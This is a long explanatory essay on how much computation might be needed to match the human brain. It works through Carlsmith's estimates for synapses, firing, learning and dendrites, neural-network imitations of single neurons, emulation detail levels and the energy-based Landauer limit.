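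The arithmetic doesn't have to be very precise either. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be enough, which is more than the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues gave as a minimum for each synapse.

One FLOP per spike is a guess about which details matter. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs per spike to cover complications that neuroscientists had identified and some they might have missed.

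### Changing one assumption at a time

At an average of one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the estimate is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An average of 10 spikes per second would make it ten times higher. Carlsmith considered that rate possible but unlikely, since Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Random transmitter release adds little to the estimate. At some synapses, most spikes fail to release any transmitter, so a realistic model might have to draw a random number each time a spike arrives. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected the draw for a synapse with ten vesicles, at 8-bit precision, to use about as much energy as one FLOP. However, Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith it was an open question whether the brain manipulates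 this randomness in more complicated ways.

A synapse's receptor channels also take some milliseconds to open and close, and the exact shape of the response can affect when the neuron fires. In 2010 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for this response, plus one for the synapse's weight and at least ten for learning. With 240 trillion synapses and five spikes per second, his total comes to about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which he offered as a lower bound. At Lennie's lower firing rate of 0.16 spikes per second, the same 50 or so FLOPs per spike would give only about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise the channels' behaviour or leave it out, while another stressed the slow currents through NMDA receptors.

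Updating every synapse at regular intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived, changes the estimate most. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. At 40 FLOPs per update, the total would be 4 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per second.

| Change to the starting case | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None: 1 spike per second, 1 FLOP per spike | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 spikes per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
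| 10 spikes per second | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| Random release, at 1 extra FLOP per spike | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 40 FLOPs per spike for the response over time | 4 × 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Every synapse updated each millisecond, 1 FLOP per update | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |

When some experts estimate how much computation a simulation needs, they assume by default that it updates every synapse at every step. In the starting case, though, a synapse receives a spike in only one millisecond out of a thousand, and there is nothing to calculate in between if its weight stays the same. Even when responses fade over many milliseconds, a program can keep one fading total for the whole neuron instead of updating every synapse, as long as the responses simply add together and fade at the same rate. Modha's group at IBM, which ran the cat-sized simulation that Markram attacked, updated its neurons at every step but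 its synapses only when spikes arrived.

Ordinary AI hardware wastes operations multiplying by zeros, and designers of some newer chips are trying to avoid this. Carlsmith treats the waste as an engineering problem, and I think the arithmetic supports him for simple synapses. A critic who defends the higher figure would need to name something in an idle synapse that changes from one millisecond to the next, affects behaviour and can't be computed with a shortcut.

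### Working out when a neuron fires

A model usually checks each neuron's voltage at every time-step to work out when it fires. These frequent checks offset the computation saved by having at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses.

Carlsmith allowed between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. The low end corresponds to one simple operation every 10 milliseconds, like the one an artificial neuron applies to its total input. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich falls in the middle. It reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons using 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The high end is enough to solve the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of how ion channels produce a spike, ten times every millisecond.

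Christiano told Open Philanthropy that a program wouldn't need to check at every step. It could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all its spikes at once. The period couldn't be longer than a spike takes to travel, because neurons form loops and the program might otherwise miss the neuron's influence on its own inputs.

These three models all treat the neuron as a single unit and leave out any separate calculations in its dendrites. If this part of the budget is too low, that omission is the most likely reason.

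### The cost of learning

All the figures so far assume fixed weights, except for the ten FLOPs Sarpeshkar set aside for learning. People can learn new tasks, so a machine that matched the brain would have to learn them too. Carlsmith allowed from less than one to 100 FLOPs for learning per spike at a synapse, so learning would take at most 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Some changes to synapses are rare. In adult mice, 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines disappear in two weeks, and about as many form. If 10¹⁴ human synapses changed at the 5 percent rate, about four million would disappear and four million would form every second, while at least ten trillion spikes reached synapses in the same time. A program could use a million FLOPs for each new or lost synapse and still need less than 10¹³ FLOP/s for these changes.

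Changes in weight happen more often, and the computation they require depends on how the brain learns, which nobody knows. In Hebbian models, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. Gradient descent, the method behind most artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network with fixed weights, because it also passes information about errors backwards through the connections. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

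Carlsmith gives a very uncertain estimate that Benna and Fusi's linked-beaker model of the synapse needs 2 to 30 times as many operations per second as a model with one variable per synapse. The lower end has some practical support. When Kaplanis and his co-authors gave each synapse in their learning agents 30 extra variables, the programs took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

Other kinds of learning could take far more computation. Second-order methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and the computation they need rises steeply with the size of the network. If it rose with the square of the number of synapses, one learning step would take at least 10²⁸ FLOPs. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain could work this way, and Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that it does.

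The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested, more plausibly, that the brain might tune its ion channels as well as its synapses. This would raise the estimate, because the brain has many more channels than synapses. The estimate would also rise if the chemistry of learning needed continual updates even while a synapse's weight stayed the same. If these updates came every millisecond, each FLOP per update would add 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Some forms of plasticity depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, but a program can follow the simplest timing rules without updating every millisecond, by recording when the last spike arrived and doing the arithmetic when the next one comes.

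Carlsmith also tried using energy to put an upper limit on the computation needed for learning. He attributed more than half of the neocortex's energy to standard signalling, which would leave less than half for learning and everything else. However, he appears to have double-counted the 13 percent used by spikes. In Lennie's breakdown, maintaining the resting voltage of neurons takes 28 percent and reversing the ion flows from spikes takes 13, for a total of 41. The correction matters little, since the argument would still suggest a factor of somewhat over two. The argument is weak evidence anyway, because a process that uses hardly any energy in a cell can take an enormous number of operations to simulate.

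Learning remains one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Carlsmith didn't think this alone was a good reason to expect a higher number, since a learning rule that takes a lot of computation can be possible without being the best guess.

### Neuromodulators, glia and other signals

The calculation has so far left out many signals. Some clearly affect behaviour, but they raise the estimate only if reproducing them takes a lot of computation compared with reproducing the spikes.

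Neuromodulators are chemicals that regulate the activity of groups of neurons, and they can transform how a circuit responds. Many spread slowly through the fluid between cells and reach a whole population at once, so a program could represent such a signal with a few numbers shared by all those cells. Neuropeptides, a class of larger signalling molecules, are also released rarely. In one well-studied system, a nerve ending releases a single vesicle of them for about every 400 spikes.

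Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, do more than keep neurons alive. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes build up evidence that the animal's actions are failing and then make it change its behaviour. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the ten to one that textbooks long claimed. Even if every glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total computation needed would less than double, by Carlsmith's reckoning. Counting cells may understate their role, since one human astrocyte may influence about two million synapses and astrocytes can respond to activity at a single synapse. But a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which would be surprising if glia did most of the brain's computing.

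Electrical synapses, where current flows directly between two cells in a fraction of a millisecond, often in both directions, are harder to dismiss. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, said that a model could treat them as connections that update at every time-step. With millisecond steps, one electrical synapse would then need as many updates as a thousand chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. Electrical synapses are much rarer than chemical ones, but they would still dominate the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith guessed that they add little, mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor. He relied on similar impressions for unusual forms of signalling along axons, and said he didn't feel well informed about them.

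The electric fields that active neurons create probably matter less. They seem to shift a neighbouring cell's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire.

### Enough operations and required operations

Carlsmith's budgets for synapses, firing and learning add up to between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he kept the range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because he thought the factor of three suggested more precision than he had. He didn't work out the three budgets independently, so their close agreement is no evidence that any of them is right. He started from one FLOP per spike and observed that an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover many complications.

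A few researchers have published much higher figures. Paul Thagard, a philosopher, estimated 10²¹ calculations per second in 2002 by counting both neurons and proteins as processors. His approach resembles Smith's comparison between a synapse and a microprocessor. His count includes much molecular activity that may never change a signal to another cell.

After considering all four methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10 percent. Both estimates assume the right software, which he warned "may be very hard to create". They are subjective probabilities, and they leave a substantial chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low.

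The computing power that is enough to match the brain may be far more than the minimum required. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, explains this with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river, and the only similar bridge you know contains 100,000 bricks. Then 100,000 bricks must be enough, but a better design might need far fewer, and you can't find out how many by counting the bricks in the old bridge. The brain doesn't perform FLOPs, so it is more like a bridge made of steel, for which you would first have to estimate how many bricks could replace the steel.

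Because of this distinction, the compute version of the objection is incomplete. If synapses turn out to do ten times as much as expected, copying them could take ten times as much computation, but the number of operations a machine needs for the same tasks might not change.

Estimating computing power by counting parts can give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith applied his own approach to the V100, a processor made for AI, as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. An estimate based on synapses could be too high in the same way, or too low if the activity that matters takes place at a finer scale.

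Christiano thought the brain might be better evidence of the minimum than the bridge comparison implies. He told Open Philanthropy that people can do so many kinds of tasks that the brain's method is probably close to the most efficient one for at least some of them. He compared the brain to a computer from the 1960s, which already ran nearly optimal programs for jobs such as sorting. If one of those tasks also uses most of the brain's capacity, a machine couldn't match people at everything with far fewer operations. Carlsmith reported this argument but didn't investigate it.

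Several of the experts he consulted favoured higher estimates or thought there was too little evidence for any estimate. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a worm's nervous system, doubted that very simple models of neurons would be good enough and preferred to plan for the worst case. Eric Jonas said that activity in dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, and that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis.

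These experts were not a representative sample of neuroscientists. Carlsmith found them partly through recommendations and professional and social connections, and only some of the people he approached were willing to talk. He thought the selection probably favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. Many of the experts told him that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, the tradition a scientist trained in, or a wish for their own research to matter.

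## How much computation dendrites add to a single neuron

The neuron models in Carlsmith's budget leave out dendrites, and estimates of how much computation dendrites add vary widely. For a single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, some models of dendrites need only a few extra additions, while one well-known model needs about ten million multiplications every millisecond.

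### Why place and order matter

A dendrite works like a leaky cable. A signal that starts near the tip is smaller and more spread out by the time it reaches the cell body, so a synapse's effect depends partly on its location.

NMDA receptors, whose channels stay blocked until the local voltage rises, make the location of synapses matter much more. If several neighbouring synapses receive spikes at about the same time, current through their AMPA receptors raises the local voltage and unblocks some NMDA channels. These let in more current, which raises the voltage further and unblocks more channels. Past a certain point, this feedback produces a dendritic spike, a large jump in voltage that stays mostly within one part of the tree. A cluster of active synapses can trigger a dendritic spike when the same number scattered across the tree would not. Other dendritic spikes depend on sodium or calcium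 channels. Spikes from the cell body can also travel back up the dendrites, and one that coincides with the right input there can trigger a burst of firing.

The order in which inputs arrive also affects a neuron's response. In 2010, Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser activated synapses one after another along a single dendritic branch, in both experiments and simulations. The cell responded more strongly when the sequence ran from the tip towards the cell body than in reverse. If a neuron simply added up equally strong inputs, the order would make no difference.

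Dendrites spike often in living animals. Carlsmith cites recordings by Moore and colleagues (2017), in which dendrites produced about five times as many spikes as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as many during exploration. This activity uses energy, so it probably does something useful, though its function may not be complicated. Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that some active dendrites may just boost distant inputs that would otherwise fade, which would make the cell behave more like a simple adder.

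### Simple networks that behave like neurons

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel tried to replace a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron with a very small artificial network. A one-layer network, which summed all the inputs and applied one nonlinear function to the total, explained 82 percent of the variance in the cell's response. When they gave each dendritic branch its own nonlinear function and combined the results at the cell body, the resulting two-layer network explained 94 percent.

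So the branches mattered, but the simple adder had already captured most of the behaviour. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) simulated another cell with inputs like those in a living brain and found that an even simpler description, a single nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree, was more than 90 percent accurate.

Human neurons have at least one feature that these models lack. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020), who recorded from the dendrites and cell bodies of human neurons in tissue from operations for epilepsy or tumours. Gidon's group found a new kind of calcium spike, which is largest when the input just reaches the threshold and gets smaller as the input grows.

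A spike like this could compute "exclusive or", which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that adds its inputs and fires above a threshold can't do this, because if each input is enough on its own, both together are also enough. Computing "exclusive or" with such units usually takes a network of at least two layers. Gidon's group observed the spikes in real cells but demonstrated "exclusive or" in a simulated neuron.

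This is good evidence that one human neuron can do more than a simple adder. It's much weaker evidence that neurons take a lot of computation to imitate, since a program could reproduce the effect with a function that rises and then falls, which takes only a few operations. Carlsmith gives a similar example of a locust neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions. Researchers think elaborate electrical activity in its dendrites and cell body carries out logarithms, additions and multiplications, which a computer can do directly.

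### A seven-layer network for one cell

The highest figures come from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020), a preprint that *Neuron* published in revised form in 2021. The three researchers, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron.

They simulated the neuron with an existing model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The model has the branching shape of a real cell and 12 kinds of ion channel, and running it means solving thousands of equations. They placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each segment of dendrite, 1,278 in all, and sent in random spikes at changing rates, which made the cell fire about once a second on average. Then they trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the input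 spikes alone.

They first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard model that keeps a fading total of its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. An artificial network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. The layer 5 cell was much harder to imitate. Of the networks they tried, the one that fit well was a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each. This kind of network applies the same set of filters at every moment to a window of recent input.

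On data it had not seen in training, this network accounted for 94.6 percent of the variance in the cell's voltage. Its spike predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9911. This means that if you pick a random millisecond when the cell fired and a random one when it didn't, there is a 99.11 percent chance that the network rates a spike as more likely in the first.

That is less accurate than it sounds, because the cell is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers turned the network's ratings into spikes using a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent, so the network wrongly predicts about two spikes every second, while the cell fires only once. Many of these false alarms may be near misses, because a spike predicted one millisecond early counts as an error.

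In a control experiment, Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA conductance from the simulated cell, leaving AMPA receptors to carry the excitatory current, and increased the input so that the cell still fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units could then imitate the cell, scoring 0.9913 for spikes and accounting for 95.0 percent of the variance in voltage. The feedback through NMDA receptors therefore explains most of the difficulty. Other mechanisms also contribute, because the single hidden unit that had imitated the integrate-and-fire neuron could not fit this simplified cell.

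A single branch with NMDA receptors is much easier to imitate. When the team simulated one branch with nine synapses, a network with four hidden units did so well. Although they had trained it on random inputs, it also predicted the cell's peak response to sequences like Branco's, with a correlation of 0.99. The large network seems to be needed only when many such branches feed into the same cell.

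Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network needs, assuming that every filter covers 35 milliseconds. The number of multiplications, each followed by an addition, is

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million.

That makes roughly 10 million multiply-adds for every simulated millisecond. Each is two FLOPs, so one neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and 10¹¹ neurons take

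2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total, about 10²¹, in 2015. That is at least two million times the estimate based on one FLOP per spike at a synapse and one spike per second. If the brain's abilities depended on this much computation, human-level AI would need a far more powerful machine than most of the hardware-based forecasts assumed.

### Predicting a neuron and matching what it can do

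The study attracted wide attention, including a Quanta Magazine article, *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). A columnist for ITPro, in *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine*, concluded that each neuron "performs the work of a whole network" and that the brain's complexity therefore "explodes exponentially". Even if the first claim were true, the second wouldn't follow, because replacing each neuron with a network of fixed size multiplies the brain's total complexity by a constant.

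The first claim rests on a confusion between how hard a neuron is to predict and how much it can do. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can.

How neurons learn is a more specific reason to doubt that a neuron has the abilities of a seven-layer network. Engineers can train such a network to do many different things because they can adjust the weights in all of its layers. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning in a neuron would change only the first layer's weights, which correspond to synapses. The weights in the later layers, which describe how the cell's structure combines its inputs, would stay fixed.

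They proposed testing the neuron's abilities by teaching a layer 5 cell a task that a network of this kind can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agreed that success at a task thought to require a very large network would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that one cortical neuron could do it.

The figure of 2 × 10²¹ may also be much higher than imitating the cell requires. Beniaguev and colleagues call their network an upper bound because they tried only two types of network and their training method might have missed a smaller one that works equally well. They also required it to match both the voltage and the timing of individual spikes very closely. The brain may not need that precision, and neuroscientists disagree about when exact spike times matter and when average firing rates are enough.

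Multiplying by 10¹¹ exaggerates the total further, because it treats every neuron as a large layer 5 cell. Only about 16 billion of these neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. Counting only the cortical neurons, while still treating them all as layer 5 cells, reduces the total to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

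The brain's energy supply is another reason for doubt. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP per second. To do the equivalent of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would have to get ten FLOPs out of every molecule. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules for the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put its useful computation at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at most. This argument doesn't limit how much computation an exact imitation would need, since the imitation could use most of its operations on details that don't help the brain perform any task.

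The estimate could also be too low, because the network imitates a model of a neuron, and the model may leave out things that living neurons do. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, didn't think it was obvious that such models capture everything important. This is hard to check because researchers can't reliably measure how a real neuron responds to a chosen pattern of spikes across its whole dendritic tree.

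Experiments on living cells have so far used cruder inputs. In 2014 Richard Naud and colleagues injected varying currents into the cell body and main dendrite of layer 5 neurons in slices of brain tissue. They predicted the spikes with a model that had only two compartments and a few equations. After allowing for the cell's own variability, the model scored 72 percent, close to the 76 percent that the best models had reached for current injected into the cell body alone. The result is encouraging for simple models, but injected current bypasses the synapses and their NMDA receptors, the features that made Beniaguev's simulated cell hard to imitate.

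### Smaller models of the same cell

Beniaguev's group published its data so that others could look for more compact models. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found one about a thousand times smaller.

They suspected that the convolutional network was a poor match for how neurons work. It has no lasting internal state, so at each step it has to work out the cell's condition from a long window of past inputs. Their ELM neuron keeps a small set of numbers that fade at different rates, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates these numbers based on their current values and the recent synaptic inputs.

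Beniaguev's network had about 10 million adjustable parameters. The ELM neuron matched its accuracy in predicting spikes, an AUC of 0.991, with about 53,000 parameters, and predicted the voltage much better. Spieler and colleagues also built a version that adds up the inputs along each stretch of branch before passing the totals to the small network. It needed only 8,104 parameters. A smaller version, with 45 branches, 15 stored numbers and 5,329 parameters, had an AUC over 0.9915.

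We can use these counts for a rough estimate of cost. Both kinds of model use each parameter about once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. With 8,104 parameters, that comes to

8,104 × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s

for a neuron, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for 10¹¹ of them. This leaves out some bookkeeping at the synapses, which would raise the total somewhat but probably not tenfold. So the estimate fell by a factor of about 1,000 in three years, while the simulated cell stayed the same. Most of the apparent complexity came from the type of network that Beniaguev's group had used to measure it.

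The smaller models still had to capture dendritic computation. Accurate predictions needed between 10 and 20 stored numbers, far more than the usual simple models of neurons have, and performance fell sharply when the team removed the hidden layer. The 8,104-parameter model also relied on information about which inputs were neighbours on the dendrite. Even 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is more than ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

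Spieler and colleagues also trained ELM neurons on tasks such as adding two spoken digits. A single ELM neuron could do this, but it had to be more complex than the one that imitated the rat cell. Its training method also sends errors backwards through time, which biologists don't consider plausible for a real neuron. The team warned against drawing direct conclusions about what biological neurons can learn.

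### Are human neurons more complex?

All of this work used a model of a rat neuron, and human neurons are bigger. In layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, a human pyramidal cell has about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. A larger dendritic tree has more room for branches that work independently. Shapira and colleagues cite simulations in which a human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once without firing, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

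Ido Aizenbud and colleagues compared human and rat neurons in a 2024 preprint, using the method that Beniaguev had developed in the same laboratory. They trained networks of various depths to imitate detailed models of cells from cortical layers 2 and 3. Networks of every depth imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The group attributed this to the human cell's larger and more complex dendrites and to its NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage.

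This supports the critics, since an estimate based on rat cells could be too low for people, but it's hard to convert the result into a number of operations. Aizenbud's group used convolutional networks, which had overstated the computation needed to model the rat cell by a factor of about a thousand, so the extra difficulty of modeling human cells might shrink with a better model. The anatomical differences suggest that human cells would need about twice as much computation as rat cells if computation grew in proportion to the length of dendrite or the number of independent NMDA spikes. The difference would be larger if computation grew with the number of possible interactions between branches.

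Evidence for detailed models of human neurons is also limited, because the tissue comes from surgical patients. Shapira and colleagues note that it's still uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes.

### How much a branching tree can add

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a general reason why dendrites might not add much computation. Most proposed forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up a group of inputs, called a subunit, and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Because the dendrites form a tree, each input enters at one place and its signal passes through merging branches, so the nonlinear function can't be applied in more places than there are inputs.

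Carlsmith illustrated this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function. A point neuron, which ignores dendrites, takes

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs.

Now divide the inputs among ten subunits with 100 inputs each. Every subunit adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, and then the cell body does the same with the ten results:

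10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs.

The neuron can now do more interesting things with 11 percent more computation. Each subunit adds 11 FLOPs, ten for its nonlinear function and one to sum its result at the cell body. The maximum of 1,000 subunits would add 11,000 FLOPs, or about 11 times the computation of the point neuron. Some nonlinear functions need fewer than ten FLOPs. The most common one in artificial networks sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, which takes less than one FLOP.

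The limit depends on the branches staying fairly separate. If every subunit could receive every input, as units in many artificial networks do, there would be many times more additions. Spikes that travel back up the tree do allow some communication between branches. Several of Carlsmith's experts found the argument plausible, but Druckmann was sceptical.

A bigger problem with using this argument to defend the low estimates is that it assumes the point neuron adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step, while the low estimates count an addition only when a spike arrives. If each input spikes once per second, the whole neuron averages only one addition per millisecond. Even a few nonlinear functions can then account for most of the computation if the computer has to recalculate them every millisecond.

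Suppose the cell body and all the subunits update every millisecond. A point neuron then needs one FLOP for its addition and ten for its nonlinear function, or 11 in total. Ten subunits add 110 FLOPs, so the neuron needs 11 times as much computation as a point neuron, whereas before they added only 11 percent. With a hundred subunits it needs 101 times as much, so the limit of 11 no longer applies.

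The total depends heavily on how many subunits a neuron needs. Stephen Baccus, another of Carlsmith's experts, recalled that Mel had estimated about five. The simulated human cell could produce 25 separate NMDA spikes, and the smallest ELM neuron had 45 branches. With 45 subunits updating every millisecond, a neuron would need about 500 FLOPs per millisecond, and the brain about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

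A program might save some of this computation by updating a branch only while it is responding to input. With 1,000 inputs divided among 100 branches, each branch would receive about ten spikes per second. But the NMDA current in Beniaguev's model fades over about 70 milliseconds, so a branch would be responding to a recent spike, and so need updating, about half of the time. Longer time steps might save more, because a current that fades so slowly doesn't always need an update every millisecond.

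The first three rows of the table show the models of firing that Carlsmith used for his budget, and the last row shows his very rough estimate for the detailed simulation that Beniaguev's network imitated.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One simple operation every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, without dendrites | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
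| 10 subunits, updated every millisecond | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 10¹⁶ |
| 100 subunits, updated every millisecond | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| ELM neuron with 8,104 parameters | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| ELM neuron with 53,000 parameters | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

The last four rows describe the same kind of rat neuron, but the amounts of computation in them differ by a factor of more than 500,000. The three artificial networks in those rows predict its spikes about equally well. A model neuron with 45 simple subunits would need only about a thirtieth as much computation as the 8,104-parameter ELM neuron. But nobody has shown that it could match the simulated cell's spikes to the millisecond, or that the brain would work worse if its neurons were less exact.

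## How much biological detail the brain's own performance depends on

A computer could model the brain in much finer detail than neurons and their branches. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how the computing power needed for a brain emulation rises with its detail. A brain emulation is a simulation that reproduces a particular nervous system's behaviour from a model of its parts. For each level of detail, they multiplied the number of things a computer would have to track in a human brain by the FLOPs per update and the number of updates per second.

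| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10⁸ groups, 10¹³ connections | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity inside neurons | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Metabolites (small molecules such as sugars) | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10,000 | 10²⁶ |
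| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ quantities | 1,000,000 | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The figure for spiking neurons is probably a mistake. Carlsmith noticed that 10¹⁵ connections, at 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 updates per second, come to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The difference hardly matters in a table that spans 28 orders of magnitude. If thinking depended on the concentrations of metabolites, a forecaster who had assumed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have underestimated the computation needed by a factor of ten billion.

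At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, an informal poll suggested that most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolites. Estimates of the computing power required differ by seven orders of magnitude across that range, and the participants were not a typical sample of neuroscientists.

### The cost of a simulation and the work of the thing simulated

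A simulation can do far more computation than the thing it simulates. Carlsmith gives the example of the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that ran at about a million clock ticks per second. Enthusiasts wrote a program that simulated every transistor in it. On a computer running at about a billion ticks per second, the simulated chip ran at only about a thousand, so the computer used about a million of its own ticks for each simulated tick. The newer computer could have produced the chip's answers with a tiny fraction of that computation by doing the same sums directly.

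Only someone who knows what the chip is doing can take that shortcut. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried to work this out for a simulated 6502, using the methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They could record and alter anything in the chip, and they found interesting patterns, but these didn't explain how it processes information. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brains, to which they have much poorer access.

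Sandberg and Bostrom proposed an experiment to find out how much detail a model of the brain needs. Researchers would build a model at the finest possible resolution, then remove detail until its behaviour changed. The experiment requires a detailed model that behaves correctly, and in 2020 Carlsmith found that neuroscientists didn't have one even for a simple animal.

### What the brain's energy supply allows

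Physics offers a way to limit the brain's computation without knowing how it works. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. Before the erasure a memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The lost information has to end up somewhere, and it ends up as disorder in the surroundings. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that comes to

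1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Two other calculations agree. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives the same minimum energy per bit, and *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) assumes a 10-watt brain and gets 3 × 10²¹ bits per second. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) gives a higher limit of 1.6 × 10²² operations per second because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. He didn't explain that number, but the formula gives it if you use the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so it looks like a mistake. It raises the limit by a factor of a little over two.

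The limit on how fast a brain can erase bits is more than a thousand times lower than the rate of computation needed to simulate its metabolites, and 21 orders of magnitude lower than the rate needed to simulate its individual molecules. Most of the arithmetic in such a simulation would go into tracking the movements and collisions of molecules, which involve no calculation in the brain itself.

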